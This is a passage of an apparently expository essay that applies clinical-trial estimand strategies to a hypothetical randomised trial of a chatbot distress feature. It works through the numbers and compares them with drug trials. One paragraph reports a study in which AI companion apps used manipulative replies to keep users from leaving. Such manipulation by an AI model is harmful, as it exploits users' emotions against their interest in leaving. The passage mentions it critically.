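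In another scenario, users can still switch providers, but every provider has adopted the measure, so switching does not avoid it. A legislator considering whether to make distress features compulsory would want to compare this scenario with one in which no chatbot has such a feature. This trial provides little evidence about that comparison because it randomised one company's users and changed nothing at other companies. Other companies' versions might work better or worse. If every chatbot had the feature, people who dislike it might give up chatbots altogether or run a model on their own computers, and nobody in the trial faced that choice.

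E9(R1) therefore recommends that anyone who uses the hypothetical strategy make the scenario clear. The FDA edition gives the example of the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that no medication was available or that the patient did not need any. "If the user does not leave" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that there is no off switch, in which case the user is stuck with a feature they dislike and may stop telling the chatbot anything that would set it off. It could also mean that the feature no longer annoys the user, who then has no reason to withhold anything. The assumed 2% risk is believable in the second case but much less so in the first.

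The scenario should also be relevant to a decision. The guideline accepts that it can be useful to suppose that patients had no rescue medication. A trial must offer this medication for ethical reasons, but a doctor may still want to know how the drug performs without it. The guideline is much more reserved about supposing that patients who stopped because of side effects had carried on, and notes that being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that the patient could not have done well on it. The 2,000 driven-away users resemble the patients with side effects, so a developer that reported only the 1.3 points would be ignoring the feature's main defect, which is that it drives users away.

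### Three conditions for estimating it

Bartlett and Daniel (2025), in *The role of post intercurrent event data*, set out what an analyst must assume to estimate E[Y(a, 0)]. Suppose the developer gave everyone a questionnaire at enrolment, and it sorts each arm into 7,000 low-risk and 3,000 high-risk users. The high-risk users are the two groups in the example that leave at least one arm. X denotes the risk level.

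- Consistency: for a user who stayed, the recorded outcome is Y(a, 0). The scenario would have made no difference to that person.
- No unmeasured common causes of leaving and harm: among users in the same arm with the same X, those who left would have had the same average risk, had they stayed, as those who did stay.
- Positivity: in each arm, some users at every risk level stay, or P(L = 0 | A = a, X = x) > 0.

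These are the conditions from the opening section, now applied to leaving. A coin toss guaranteed two of them for the choice of arm, but users decide for themselves whether to leave. If the conditions hold, the analyst can take the stayers' risk at each level of X and average it over everyone in the arm:

E[Y(a, 0)] = Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y | A = a, L = 0, X = x]

This works in the control arm. Of its 3,000 high-risk users, 2,000 stay, and 80 of those who stay have a crisis, a risk of 4%. Applying that risk to all 3,000 gives 120 crises. Adding the 140 crises among low-risk users gives the correct total of 260.

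In the measure arm all 3,000 high-risk users leave, so the trial has no data on what the feature does for high-risk people who keep using it. Vansteelandt and Van Lancker describe the same problem in drug trials, where patients withdrawn from treatment after an adverse event often have no comparable patients who continued. Recruiting ten times as many users would not help, because all 30,000 high-risk users in the measure arm would leave.

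Statistical software may produce an estimate anyway. *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2021) considers diabetes trials whose protocol requires rescue treatment for every patient above a blood-sugar threshold, which also breaks positivity. It shows that a weighting method then returns the plain average among patients who had no rescue treatment. For the distress feature, that average is 70 out of 7,000, or 1.0%. The estimated fall from the control arm's 2.6% is therefore 1.6 percentage points, but the true fall is 1.3.

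A regression model instead extrapolates from the risks observed in the trial, where the feature cut low-risk users' risk from 2% to 1% and high-risk users' risk without the feature was 4%. A model that assumes the same proportional cut for everyone predicts a risk of 2% for high-risk users with the feature, which is correct. A model that assumes the same absolute cut predicts 3%, which means 160 crises in the measure arm and a fall of 1.0 points. Both models fit the trial's data perfectly, so only evidence from outside the trial could favour one of them.

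### Weighting the few who stay

Now suppose the feature is a little less irritating, so 600 of the 3,000 high-risk users in the measure arm keep it, and 12 of them have a crisis. The arm now has 7,600 stayers, 82 of whom have a crisis. An analyst who ignores the leavers would report a risk of 82/7,600, or 1.08%. That is too low, because high-risk users make up 30% of the arm but only 8% of its stayers.

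Inverse probability weighting corrects the mixture. Each stayer gets a weight equal to one divided by the probability that a user of that kind stays:

W = 1 / P(L = 0 | A, X)

All the low-risk users stay, so each has a weight of 1. A high-risk user stays with probability 600/3,000, or one in five, so each of the 600 who stay has a weight of 5, representing themselves and four people who left. The weighted number of crises is 70 + 5 × 12 = 130 and the weighted number of users is 7,000 + 5 × 600 = 10,000, so the risk is 1.3%. In the control arm each high-risk stayer has a weight of 1.5, which again gives a risk of 2.6%.

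Large weights make the estimate less precise. Each further crisis among the 600 would add five to the total, so if chance had produced 18 crises instead of 12, the estimated risk would be 1.6%. The standard error of the measure arm's risk is about 0.19 points, against 0.11 if all 3,000 had stayed. Even so, a trial of this size would easily detect the estimated effect, a fall of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 1.8). It has only a one-in-four chance of detecting the treatment policy effect.

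However, the interval accounts only for chance, and the larger danger is that the 600 differ from the 2,400 who left. Somebody who loses a job in the first week may become both more likely to have a crisis and less willing to put up with a chatbot that keeps suggesting a helpline, and an enrolment questionnaire would not record the job loss. If 3% of the 2,400 would have had a crisis had they stayed, the measure arm would have had 154 crises and the fall would be 1.1 points, but the trial's data would look the same.

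When people leave throughout the trial, the analyst needs to know what was happening to them shortly before they left, and must calculate a probability of staying for each period. A user who had an 80% chance of staying through the first month and then a 50% chance of staying through the second would have a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5), or 2.5. A chatbot company has better data for this than most drug trials do, because it has a record of what users said up to the day they left. But the conversations won't contain everything that matters, and people who are about to leave may already have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

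A developer could also try to get more high-risk users to stay, for example by paying some of them to keep the feature on. This would help with positivity, but the trial could then no longer give a clean treatment policy estimate. The FDA edition warns that a trial design suited to one estimand may not suit another.

### Crises after leaving

Bartlett and Daniel recommend leaving outcomes recorded after the intercurrent event out of estimates of a hypothetical effect. They found that such data add precision only if the analyst assumes that the event's effect is the same for different kinds of patient, and that the gain is usually modest even when this is true. Following this advice, a developer that followed everyone for the treatment policy estimate would leave out its records of 170 crises among the 3,000 measure-arm users who left.

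In the distress feature example, an analyst would underestimate the effect by assuming that leaving adds the same risk in both arms. Among high-risk users in the control arm, the risk was 5% for those who left and 4% for those who stayed, so leaving appears to add one point. In the measure arm, the leavers' risk was 5.7%. Subtracting one point gives an estimated risk of 4.7% had they stayed, which implies 210 crises in the measure arm and a fall of only 0.5 points. But leaving added 3.7 points in that arm, because those users lost the feature's protection and most of them went to a more dangerous model.

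Like the dupilumab trial, other trials have estimated a hypothetical effect under the label "intention to treat". *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) points out that many analyses with that label stopped following people at the intercurrent event, and so may have estimated a hypothetical effect by accident. For the distress feature, dropping everyone who left gives the previous section's fall of 1.4 points, close to the 1.3 points for the scenario in which nobody leaves. Dropping the leavers makes the estimated risk too low in both arms, and the two figures are close only because these errors happen to mostly cancel.

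### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

In the original example, where no high-risk user keeps the feature, the developer can still calculate how high these users' risk would have to be, had they stayed, for the benefit to disappear. If nobody had left, the control arm would have had 260 crises. Low-risk users in the measure arm account for 70, so the 3,000 leavers would need to have had 190 for the arms to be equal, which is a risk of 6.3%, compared with the assumed 2%.

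That margin is wide. High-risk users on the plain chatbot have a risk of 4%, so the feature would have to raise their risk by more than half before the benefit vanished. If it had no effect on them, the measure arm would have 190 crises and the fall would be 0.7 points. A developer willing to assume only that the feature does not harm high-risk users who keep it could therefore claim a fall of at least 0.7 points. That assumption might be wrong, since someone who feels brushed off by a helpline message could do worse.

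In the previous section, by contrast, the treatment policy benefit disappeared if the leavers' risk was overestimated by one point. Researchers can check that risk in hospital records, but no record can show how the same people would have fared with the feature on.

### The case for making this the main strategy

The strongest advocates of hypothetical strategies are statisticians in the drug industry. In *Implementation of ICH E9 (R1)*, Qu and Lipkovich (2021), both then at Eli Lilly, argue that trials should use these strategies for most intercurrent events. They were writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when lockdowns and closed clinics were interrupting treatment in trials worldwide. A treatment policy estimate from such a trial would include the effect of the lockdowns. More generally, they say, patients change treatment according to their own rules, which no protocol describes, and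 the treatment policy effect averages over those rules. A doctor whose patients follow different rules can't tell how far the result applies.

Rescue medication is another reason to estimate the hypothetical effect. Qu, Shurzinske and Sethuraman (2020), in *Defining Estimands Using a Mix of Strategies to Handle Intercurrent Events*, reanalysed AWARD-1, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in which many placebo patients had an intercurrent event because their treatment was not working. Over 26 weeks, the placebo group's long-term blood sugar fell by 0.64 percentage points if the analysts included measurements taken after rescue, and by 0.41 if they excluded them. Rescue medication made the placebo look better, and so made dulaglutide look less effective by comparison.

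The argument applies quite well to chatbots. If a rival ran a free promotion halfway through the trial and users in both arms left because of it, few people would want the estimate for the distress feature to depend on that promotion.

But Qu and Lipkovich assume continued treatment mainly for patients who stop for reasons unrelated to the drug. For patients who stop because of side effects, they suggest assuming either no treatment from the start or treatment only until stopping. For the distress feature, "no treatment" means the plain chatbot. Suppose the 1,000 users who leave in either arm do so because the subscription price went up. Following Qu and Lipkovich, the developer would assume that these users stayed and kept the feature, which gives 20 crises in the measure arm. It would assume that the 2,000 users whom the feature drove away had the plain chatbot throughout, which gives 80.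 With 70 among the low-risk users, the total is 170, against 260 in the control arm. The fall is 0.9 points, so even the strategy's advocates would not report 1.3 for this feature.

### Defining the treatment as a rule

Hernán and colleagues would avoid having to choose a scenario by specifying the treatment more carefully. In their target trial framework, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, whether or not they can run it. The protocol gives the eligibility criteria, treatment strategies, method of assignment, outcome, follow-up period and comparison of interest. A treatment strategy is a rule for what to do over time, such as their semaglutide plan, which sets out in advance when a patient should adjust the dose, stop or switch.

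The per-protocol effect is the difference in risk if everyone had followed the rule assigned to them. Stensrud and Dukes write such effects as a comparison of E[Y^g] with E[Y^g′], where g and g′ are the two rules. A rule may depend on what has happened to the person so far. The scenario in which nobody leaves is a special case, where the rule is "keep the feature on whatever happens".

Hernán and colleagues object that the hypothetical strategy puts realistic and unrealistic rules under one name. People follow rules such as "take the drug unless it makes you seriously ill", but nobody follows "take the drug however ill it makes you", so there are no data on the second rule and, they argue, no decision that depends on it. They also think the label is dangerous because investigators may use it without realising that they need to adjust for what was happening to patients before they stopped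 treatment. *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023) cites work by Scharfstein (2019) showing that a precise enough description of the treatment can make the notion of an intercurrent event unnecessary.

In their form, the trial of the distress feature might look like this:

- Eligibility: users of the chatbot who agree to twelve weeks of follow-up through health records.
- Strategy g: use the chatbot with the feature on. Turn the feature off whenever it is unwelcome, and carry on with the plain chatbot. Do not move to another model.
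- Strategy g′: use the plain chatbot, and do not move to another model.
- Assignment: at random.
- Outcome: a crisis that needs emergency care.
- Follow-up: from assignment to the end of week 12.
- Comparison: the difference in risk if everyone had followed the assigned strategy.

A user who turns the feature off follows the rule g, but one who moves to a rival breaks it. To estimate the effect, the analyst stops counting users' outcomes once they break the rule and gives extra weight to similar users who kept to it.

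If everyone followed these rules, the 2,000 users who dislike the feature would turn it off and face the plain chatbot's 4% risk, which gives 80 crises. The 1,000 who left over the price would have stayed with the feature on and had 20 crises. The total is again 170 crises against 260, a fall of 0.9 percentage points. Hernán and colleagues reject Qu and Lipkovich's approach but reach the same number, because users who turn the feature off face the same risk that Qu and Lipkovich would assume for them.

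The rule is still the better way to get this result, because it describes something a developer could offer and a user could do, and it needs less guesswork. Someone who turns the feature off on the first day is using the control arm's product, so the 4% comes directly from the control arm. The remaining unknown is how the 1,000 users who left because of price would have done with the feature on. If it had not helped them at all, the fall would be 0.7 points.

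Under this framework, the developer must still choose how to handle users who leave. If the developer had written "move to another model if you like" into both strategies, everyone in the trial would have followed the rules, and the per-protocol effect would be the treatment policy effect of 0.3 points. Writing the rule settles the same question as choosing a strategy under E9(R1), and a developer who wants a favorable result can pick a rule that produces one. The advantage is that readers can see the rule and judge whether anyone would follow it.

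Vansteelandt and Van Lancker reasonably suggest choosing which effect to report based on what the maker will tell people to do. If a company recommends taking a drug without interruption whatever the side effects, the effect of perfect adherence is worth reporting, preferably alongside a treatment policy estimate. If it recommends stopping under certain conditions, it should report the effect of following a rule that includes those conditions. A developer that ships the feature with an off switch has accepted that some people will turn the feature off.

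### Different reasons for leaving, different strategies

An estimand can combine the hypothetical strategy for one event with the treatment policy strategy for another. The European Medicines Agency recommends this for diabetes trials, according to *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2025). The recommended analysis estimates what would have happened without rescue medication, but uses the actual outcomes for patients who stopped the trial drug.

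For the distress feature, the developer could use the hypothetical strategy for leaving over the price and the treatment policy strategy for leaving out of irritation. The price has nothing to do with the feature, and the developer could have left it alone. Irritation is a consequence of the feature, so its results should count. Let P equal 1 if a user leaves over the price and 0 if not, and let I(a) record whether the user leaves out of irritation in arm a when the price has not changed. The estimand is

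E[Y(1, I(1), P = 0)] − E[Y(0, I(0), P = 0)]

This estimate counts the crises that driven-away users actually had, 120 in the measure arm and 80 in the control arm. Users who left over price would have had 20 crises in the measure arm and 40 in the control arm if they had stayed and kept the feature. Adding the low-risk users' crises brings the totals to 210 and 260, so the crisis rate is 0.5 percentage points lower in the measure arm.

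This sum assumes that the 1,000 people who left because of the price would otherwise have stayed. They are high-risk people, like the 2,000 whom the feature irritates, so the feature might have driven them away later even if the price had stayed the same. If all of them had gone to the less guarded model and faced its 6% risk, the measure arm would have had 250 crises and the fall would be just 0.1 points. The equivalent problem arises in diabetes trials, where some patients keep taking the trial drug only because rescue medication makes up for its failings. An analyst could keep each patient's original decision about stopping while removing the rescue medication but, as Olarte Parra and colleagues point out, no trial, even an imaginary one, could bring about that combination.

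Mixing strategies also depends on knowing why people left. Qu, Shurzinske and Sethuraman sorted reasons for stopping into possible safety problems, lack of effect and administrative reasons. Some recorded reasons were vague, such as "subject's decision", so they checked blood tests and adverse event reports. When a patient had more than one reason, they gave priority to safety. A chatbot company would have to rely on its logs and an exit survey that many people won't answer. If a user leaves a day after a price rise and an hour after an unwanted helpline message, either could be the reason. Deaths from unrelated causes need to be handled separately.

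The results can differ noticeably even in a well-run drug trial. Qu, Shurzinske and Sethuraman also reanalysed IMAGINE-3, which compared a new insulin with an established one in 1,114 patients over 52 weeks. The new insulin lowered long-term blood sugar by 0.22 points more than the old one assuming everybody had completed treatment, and by 0.13 points more under the treatment policy strategy. A mixed estimand gave 0.17. It assumed completion except for patients who stopped for possible safety reasons, and it scored those on the new insulin 0.4 points worse than if they had taken the old one, which was the trial's limit for an acceptable shortfall. The estimates for the distress feature vary much more, from 0.3 to 1.3 points, because more people leave and leaving is itself dangerous.

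### What the developer could claim

Product claims often take this form without using the word "hypothetical". Vansteelandt and Van Lancker note that "if this treatment is taken as labeled" describes a hypothetical estimand, and "when used as intended" does the same for software.

If 600 high-risk users had kept the feature, the developer could say, "We estimate that if none of our users had switched the feature off or moved to another model, their twelve-week risk of a crisis needing emergency care would have been 1.3% with the feature and 2.6% without it. This assumes that high-risk users who left would have fared like those who stayed." In the original trial, where no high-risk user kept it, the developer could claim only that the feature would have lowered the risk if high-risk users' risk with it on was below 6.3%. Neither statement predicts how many crises the feature will prevent once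 the developer turns it on for everyone and users can leave.

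## Composite: counting leaving as a bad outcome

The hypothetical strategy depends on guesses about how users who left would have fared if they had stayed. The composite strategy avoids this by changing the variable from "had a crisis" to "had a crisis or left" ("harmed or left" for short).

Let C(a) be the new outcome for a user in arm a. It equals 1 if the user leaves, and otherwise it is the same as Y(a). The estimand is

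E[C(1)] − E[C(0)]

In the measure arm, 3,000 users leave and 70 of the 7,000 who stay have a crisis, so 3,070 users have the bad outcome. In the control arm, 1,000 leave and 220 of the 9,000 who stay have a crisis, so 1,220 do. The rate of bad outcomes is therefore 30.7% in the measure arm and 12.2% in the control arm. It is 18.5 percentage points higher with the measure, even though the measure cut the total number of crises from 270 to 240.

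Leaving adds 20 percentage points to the difference, and crises among people who stayed subtract only 1.5. Crises are so rare that preventing them could hardly have changed the result. Even if the feature had prevented every crisis among the people who kept it, the rate of bad outcomes would still have been 30.0% with the feature and 12.2% without it. To break even, the feature could have driven away at most about 110 of its 10,000 users, but it drove away 2,000.

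The composite also misses most of the harm in the measure arm, because someone who leaves is already counted as having a bad outcome and a later crisis doesn't change the count. It leaves out 170 of the measure arm's 240 crises, but only 50 of the control arm's 270. The measure arm's rate would be 30.7% whether the less guarded model was perfectly safe or twice as dangerous.

In return, randomisation alone is enough to identify the estimate, even if something unmeasured, such as losing a job, causes people both to leave and to have a crisis, as *Single-World Intervention Graphs for Defining, Identifying, and Communicating Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2022) shows. The developer also doesn't need to trace anyone who has left. The closest medical equivalent, in *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018), combines a side effect, stopping treatment and death into one outcome, so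 it requires no data on side effects after a patient stops treatment.

Composites are popular mainly because they produce more events, so a trial needs fewer participants, according to *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024). With the sample-size formula from the treatment policy section, about 77 users per arm would give 80% power to detect the difference between 30.7% and 12.2%, while detecting the effect on crises would take 43,000. But only about two of the 77 users in each arm would have a crisis, so the trial would in effect test whether people put up with the feature.

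### When the event settles the outcome

The strategy is sound when the intercurrent event is itself a failure for the person. Death is the clearest case in the FDA edition. In a trial of physical functioning, patients who die have no final score, and an average over the survivors could make a treatment look good because it killed the weakest patients. The guideline solves this by giving patients who die a value that reflects no ability to function. Cancer trials similarly use progression-free survival, which counts both tumour growth and death.

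The same approach can be justified when a developer suspends users after a serious incident. Suppose the outcome is a distress score from 0 to 100, collected through the app in week 12, and the developer suspends any user who has a crisis. Nobody leaves by choice, but the developer suspends 300 users in the control arm and 200 in the measure arm. If everyone else averages 30 in both arms, an analysis of the available scores would find no effect, because it would omit the people who did worst. Giving each suspended user a score of 100 raises the averages to 32.1 in the control arm and 31.4 in the measure arm. The size of that difference depends on the choice of 100, so the protocol should fix the value in advance.

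The developer must also be equally likely to learn of an incident in either arm. A feature that detects distress may reveal crises that would go unnoticed in the control arm, so the developer could suspend more people in the arm with fewer crises. A suspension over an unpaid bill gives researchers no information about harm.

Stopping treatment can also be a real failure. In HIV trials, the FDA's snapshot algorithm counts a patient as a failure if the virus is above a threshold, the measurement is missing or the patient has stopped treatment, as *Standard versus double dose dolutegravir in patients with HIV-associated tuberculosis* explains. SINGLE, a trial in 833 patients, compared a regimen containing dolutegravir with an older one containing efavirenz. After 48 weeks, 88% of the dolutegravir group and 81% of the efavirenz group counted as successes, according to the University of Washington's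 *Dolutegravir + ABC-3TC versus Efavirenz-TDF-FTC*. Side effects led 2% of the first group and 10% of the second to stop. A comment in NEJM Journal Watch (2013) attributed the difference in success to patients stopping, and noted that the drugs' effects on the virus were similar.

That composite is useful to someone choosing a regimen, because HIV drugs work only for people who can tolerate them. But it is not proof that dolutegravir suppresses the virus better.

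### What leaving a chatbot might mean

Deng and colleagues require that the intercurrent event in a composite be a clinically meaningful outcome and that the combined outcome be interpretable. Stopping HIV treatment meets the first condition because the patient then needs another treatment, but stopping use of a chatbot may not, because the person may need nothing in its place.

In the example, leaving is correlated with harm, since 5.7% of leavers in the measure arm have a crisis, compared with 1% of stayers. *Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* (2022) recommends composites particularly when the intercurrent event is correlated with the outcome and highly informative about it. But 94% of the leavers in that arm have no crisis, so leaving is a poor proxy for harm.

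Some users leave because of irritation or the price, but others leave because they are getting better. The feature directs people to human help, so one of its best results would be a user who starts seeing a therapist and stops opening the app. Every 100 such users would add about one percentage point to the measure arm's rate of bad outcomes.

Leaving can be both healthy and painful. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts about the end of relationships with AI companions in five Reddit communities. In general, people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. But one married man, who had deleted a role-play app because he was spending more and more time in its world, felt empty afterwards. It is hard to say whether a trial should count his leaving as a bad outcome.

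Losing access through a company's decision seems to be worse. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 occasions on which platforms altered or ended AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feeling and grief rose immediately in the related Reddit communities. If a change left the companion available, the study included it only if users had reacted badly, so the average change probably has milder effects. Even so, a developer that suspends users for safety reasons should not assume that the suspension is harmless to them.

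The composite strategy can also assign different outcomes to users who may face the same risk. It counts a bad outcome for a user who turns the feature off and keeps using the plain chatbot, but a good outcome for a control user on the same chatbot.

A developer that uses a composite therefore has to specify which departures count and record why people left. In the dolutegravir and tuberculosis trial, stopping dolutegravir counted as a failure unless the patient stopped because of pregnancy. Qu and colleagues suggest counting patients as non-responders if they stop because a drug isn't working.

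Records of reasons are often too vague for this. CATIE, a trial of five schizophrenia drugs in 1,493 patients, used stopping for any cause as its primary outcome, and only 26% of patients stayed on their drug, according to *Treatment persistence in patients with schizophrenia treated with lurasidone*. The most common recorded reason for stopping was "patient decision". In another schizophrenia trial, Faries, Ascher-Svanum and colleagues (2012) gave clinicians a more detailed questionnaire, described in *Construct validity of 2 measures to assess reasons for antipsychotic discontinuation*. Among patients whose recorded reason was "patient decision", the main reason was lack of benefit for 42%, side effects for 32% and something else for 26%. A chatbot's exit form with a box for "no longer want it" would similarly group different reasons together.

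Even with better records of why users leave, the composite would still make the feature look harmful in the distress-feature trial. Suppose again that the 1,000 users who leave in either arm do so over the price, and the developer stops counting their departures as bad outcomes. The rates fall to 21.2% with the feature and 2.7% without it, but the difference is still 18.5 points because both arms have the same number of these users. If the developer counts only departures by users whom the feature upset, and these are 200 of the 2,000 it drove away, the rates are 4.3% with the feature and 2.7% without it, so even 200 upset users outweigh the reduction in crises.

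### A better score from a hidden off switch

A composite can also make a product look better than it is. Suppose the developer hides the off switch and makes accounts so hard to close that the 2,000 users who would have left because of the feature all stay. They stop telling the chatbot anything that might set off the feature, so their risk remains 6%.

The measure arm still has 240 crises, but only 1,000 users now leave. Of the 9,000 who stay, 190 have a crisis, so 1,190 users (11.9%) count as "harmed or left". The control arm's rate is still 12.2%. On this composite outcome, the feature is now 0.3 points better than control instead of 18.5 points worse, though it prevents no more crises than before.

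Some companion apps already discourage people from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested apps by having a GPT model play a user, exchange four pairs of messages and then say goodbye. The manipulative replies included some that made the user feel it was too soon to go, some that implied leaving would hurt the companion, and others that pressed the user to answer a question. If similar tactics kept people from closing their accounts, they would improve the composite result too. A developer that reports a composite should describe how users could leave and how many steps it took.

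### How mild events dominate medical composites

This problem has come up most in trials of heart drugs. EMPEROR-Preserved compared empagliflozin with placebo in about 6,000 people with heart failure, and its primary outcome was cardiovascular death or admission to hospital for heart failure. This outcome occurred in 415 patients on the drug and 511 on placebo, a clear benefit. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) shows that most of the benefit came from admissions, which 259 patients had on the drug and 352 on placebo. There were 219 cardiovascular deaths on the drug and 244 on placebo. Because the analysis counted only each patient's first event, it missed 148 cardiovascular deaths that followed an admission, about a third of the total. A composite of "harmed or left" likewise misses crises that happen after a user leaves.

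Components can also move in opposite directions. In CLEAR, a trial of the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid, patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks and fewer procedures to reopen arteries, so the composite improved even though cardiovascular deaths were slightly more common. These procedures often influence the composite most. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, a review of 63 cardiovascular trials, found that the procedures had a higher event rate and a larger treatment effect than the more serious outcomes.

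The number of components seems to matter less than how common each one is. Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, compared treatment effects on 38 composites from eight kidney trials with the effects on kidney failure or cardiovascular death. The effects agreed best when kidney failure or cardiovascular death made up half to three quarters of the composite's events, and the number of components had no clear influence. In EMPA-KIDNEY, for example, the rate of the composite fell by 28%, but the estimated fall in cardiovascular death was 16%, with a confidence interval from a 40% fall to a 19% rise.

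The imbalance is much greater for the distress feature. EMPEROR-Preserved had about 1.3 patients with an admission for every cardiovascular death, while the distress-feature trial has nearly eight departures for every crisis. *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* advises more scepticism as this gap widens. An admission for heart failure is also plainly bad for the patient, whereas closing an app may do the user no harm.

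### Reporting every component

The simplest repair is to publish the components next to the composite.

| Outcome within 12 weeks | Measure arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed or left | 30.7% | 12.2% | +18.5 points |
| Left | 30.0% | 10.0% | +20.0 points |
| Harmed, before or after leaving | 2.4% | 2.7% | −0.3 points |

The table shows that the feature drives people away and modestly reduces crises. The last row must include crises that happen after users leave. If the developer counts only each user's first event, it will report 70 crises against 220, making the benefit look five times as large as it is.

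But the table lacks the composite's practical advantages. The developer has to trace the leavers to fill in the last row, and needs a far larger trial to estimate the difference in that row with reasonable power. Bellos and colleagues consider component results essential but insufficient when less important events dominate a composite. For the distress feature, the components are more useful than their combination, which adds nothing a decision maker would need.

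### Ranking the outcomes

Another fix is to rank the outcomes, so that leaving no longer counts as much as a crisis. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, proposed a method for this because conventional analyses emphasise each patient's first event, which is often the less serious one. For the distress feature, the natural ranking from worst to best is being harmed, leaving unharmed, and staying unharmed.

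| Outcome, from worst to best | Measure arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 240 | 270 |
| Left unharmed | 2,830 | 950 |
| Stayed unharmed | 6,930 | 8,780 |

The analyst pairs every user in the measure arm with every user in the control arm, which makes 100 million pairs, and compares the two users on harm. If only one was harmed, the other wins. If neither was harmed, a user who stayed beats one who left. Two harmed users tie, whether or not they left. The win ratio is the number of pairs won by the user in the measure arm divided by the number won by the user in the control arm.

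| Deciding comparison | Measure user wins | Control user wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2,635,200 | 2,335,200 | +300,000 |
| Leaving | 6,583,500 | 24,847,400 | −18,263,900 |
| Total | 9,218,700 | 27,182,600 | −17,963,900 |

The win ratio is 9,218,700 / 27,182,600, or about 0.34, so the control user wins almost three times as often as the feature user. On harm alone, the ratio would be 1.13, in the feature's favour, and the feature user's wins would exceed losses by 300,000 pairs. That is 0.3% of all pairs, exactly the treatment policy effect.

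Ranking compares each pair on harm first, but only 5% of pairs differ on harm. Another 31% differ only on leaving, and the rest are ties. As a share of all pairs, the overall result is 18.0 points against the feature, hardly better than the 18.5 points from the unranked composite. Bellos and colleagues recommend ranked outcomes for kidney trials to reduce the influence of frequent, less important events. This can work when the grave outcome is common enough to settle many pairs, but crises are much too rare here.

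The same thing happened in TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device for a leaking heart valve in 350 patients. It ranked death or valve surgery first, then admission for heart failure, then a large improvement on a quality-of-life questionnaire. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, report that the device had 2,884 wins and 2,644 losses on death or surgery, 1,948 wins and 2,871 losses on admissions, and 6,516 wins and 2,128 losses on the questionnaire. The overall win ratio was 1.48, but without the questionnaire it would have been 0.88. The patients knew whether they had received the device, so part of the improvement on the questionnaire may have been a placebo effect.

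DAPA-MI counted even less serious outcomes. The trial gave dapagliflozin or placebo to 4,017 people who had had a heart attack. When too few participants died or went into hospital with heart failure, the investigators replaced that outcome with a ranked list of seven outcomes, from death down to weight loss of at least 5%. The win ratio was 1.34, a statistically significant benefit. The hazard ratio for the original outcome was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.40. Pocock and colleagues found that weight loss contributed by far the most to the win ratio, and doubted that the analysis had captured a meaningful benefit.

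Specialists disagree about how to treat ties. Ajufo and colleagues prefer the win odds, which credits half of the ties to each arm, because the win ratio exaggerates an effect when ties are common. Pocock and colleagues would keep the win ratio and also report the difference between wins and losses, both overall and at each level. The distress feature's win odds of 0.70 is less alarming than its win ratio of 0.34, but it still wrongly suggests that the feature increases harm. The differences by level are more helpful because they show the small benefit separately from the many departures.

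A developer could instead give each outcome an explicit weight. If a crisis counts as 1 and leaving unharmed as w, the feature scores better only when w is below about 0.016, meaning that one crisis is as bad as at least 63 harmless departures. Many people would readily accept that ratio, and some would give harmless departures no weight. Pocock and colleagues note that trials have seldom used weights, partly because investigators find it hard to agree on them. But an unweighted composite still gives a departure the same weight as a crisis.

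### The claim a composite supports

The developer could say, "Within twelve weeks, 30.7% of users given the feature had a crisis needing emergency care, switched the feature off or moved to another model. Among users without the feature, 12.2% had a crisis or moved to another model." It should publish the leaving rates of 30% and 10% in the same place. These figures are good evidence that many people will not keep the feature in its present form. A critic could not conclude from them that the feature increases harm, nor could the developer conclude that it reduces harm from the 11.9% for the version with a buried off switch.

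## While on treatment: what a developer's own incident logs measure

The composite strategy counts every departure as a bad outcome. The while-on-treatment strategy instead measures only whether a user had a crisis before leaving. Someone who leaves unharmed counts as unharmed, whatever happens afterwards.

In the distress-feature trial everyone who leaves does so at the very start, so the estimand is

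E[Y(1) × (1 − L(1))] − E[Y(0) × (1 − L(0))]

The factor 1 − L sets the outcome to 0 for anyone who leaves. Each arm has 10,000 users, of whom 70 (0.7%) in the measure arm and 220 (2.2%) in the control arm have a crisis before leaving. The reduction of 1.5 percentage points is the largest under any of the strategies and five times the treatment policy estimate.

Like the composite, this estimate doesn't require following users after they leave. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 1,000 users per arm would be enough to detect the difference.

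### Two ways to lower the count

Deng, Han and Zhou (2025), in *Inference for cumulative incidences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials*, point out that a treatment can produce a while-on-treatment effect by changing the risk of the outcome, the risk of the intercurrent event, or both. If the distress feature drove nobody away, users in the measure arm would have 110 crises before leaving, 70 among the low-risk users and 40 among the 2,000 whom the feature now drives away. So 1.1 points of the fall come from what the feature does in conversation, and the other 0.4 points come from departures. Those 40 crises are missing from the count because the users at risk of them moved to another model, where they had 120.

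Real users would leave throughout the twelve weeks. Let T(a) be the time of a user's first crisis in arm a, and R(a) the time at which the user leaves. The estimand then compares the arms on the probability that a crisis happens by week t and before leaving, P(T(a) ≤ t, T(a) < R(a)). Statisticians call this the cause-specific cumulative incidence, and an analyst can build it up week by week:

F(t) = Σₛ₌₁ᵗ S(s − 1) × h(s)

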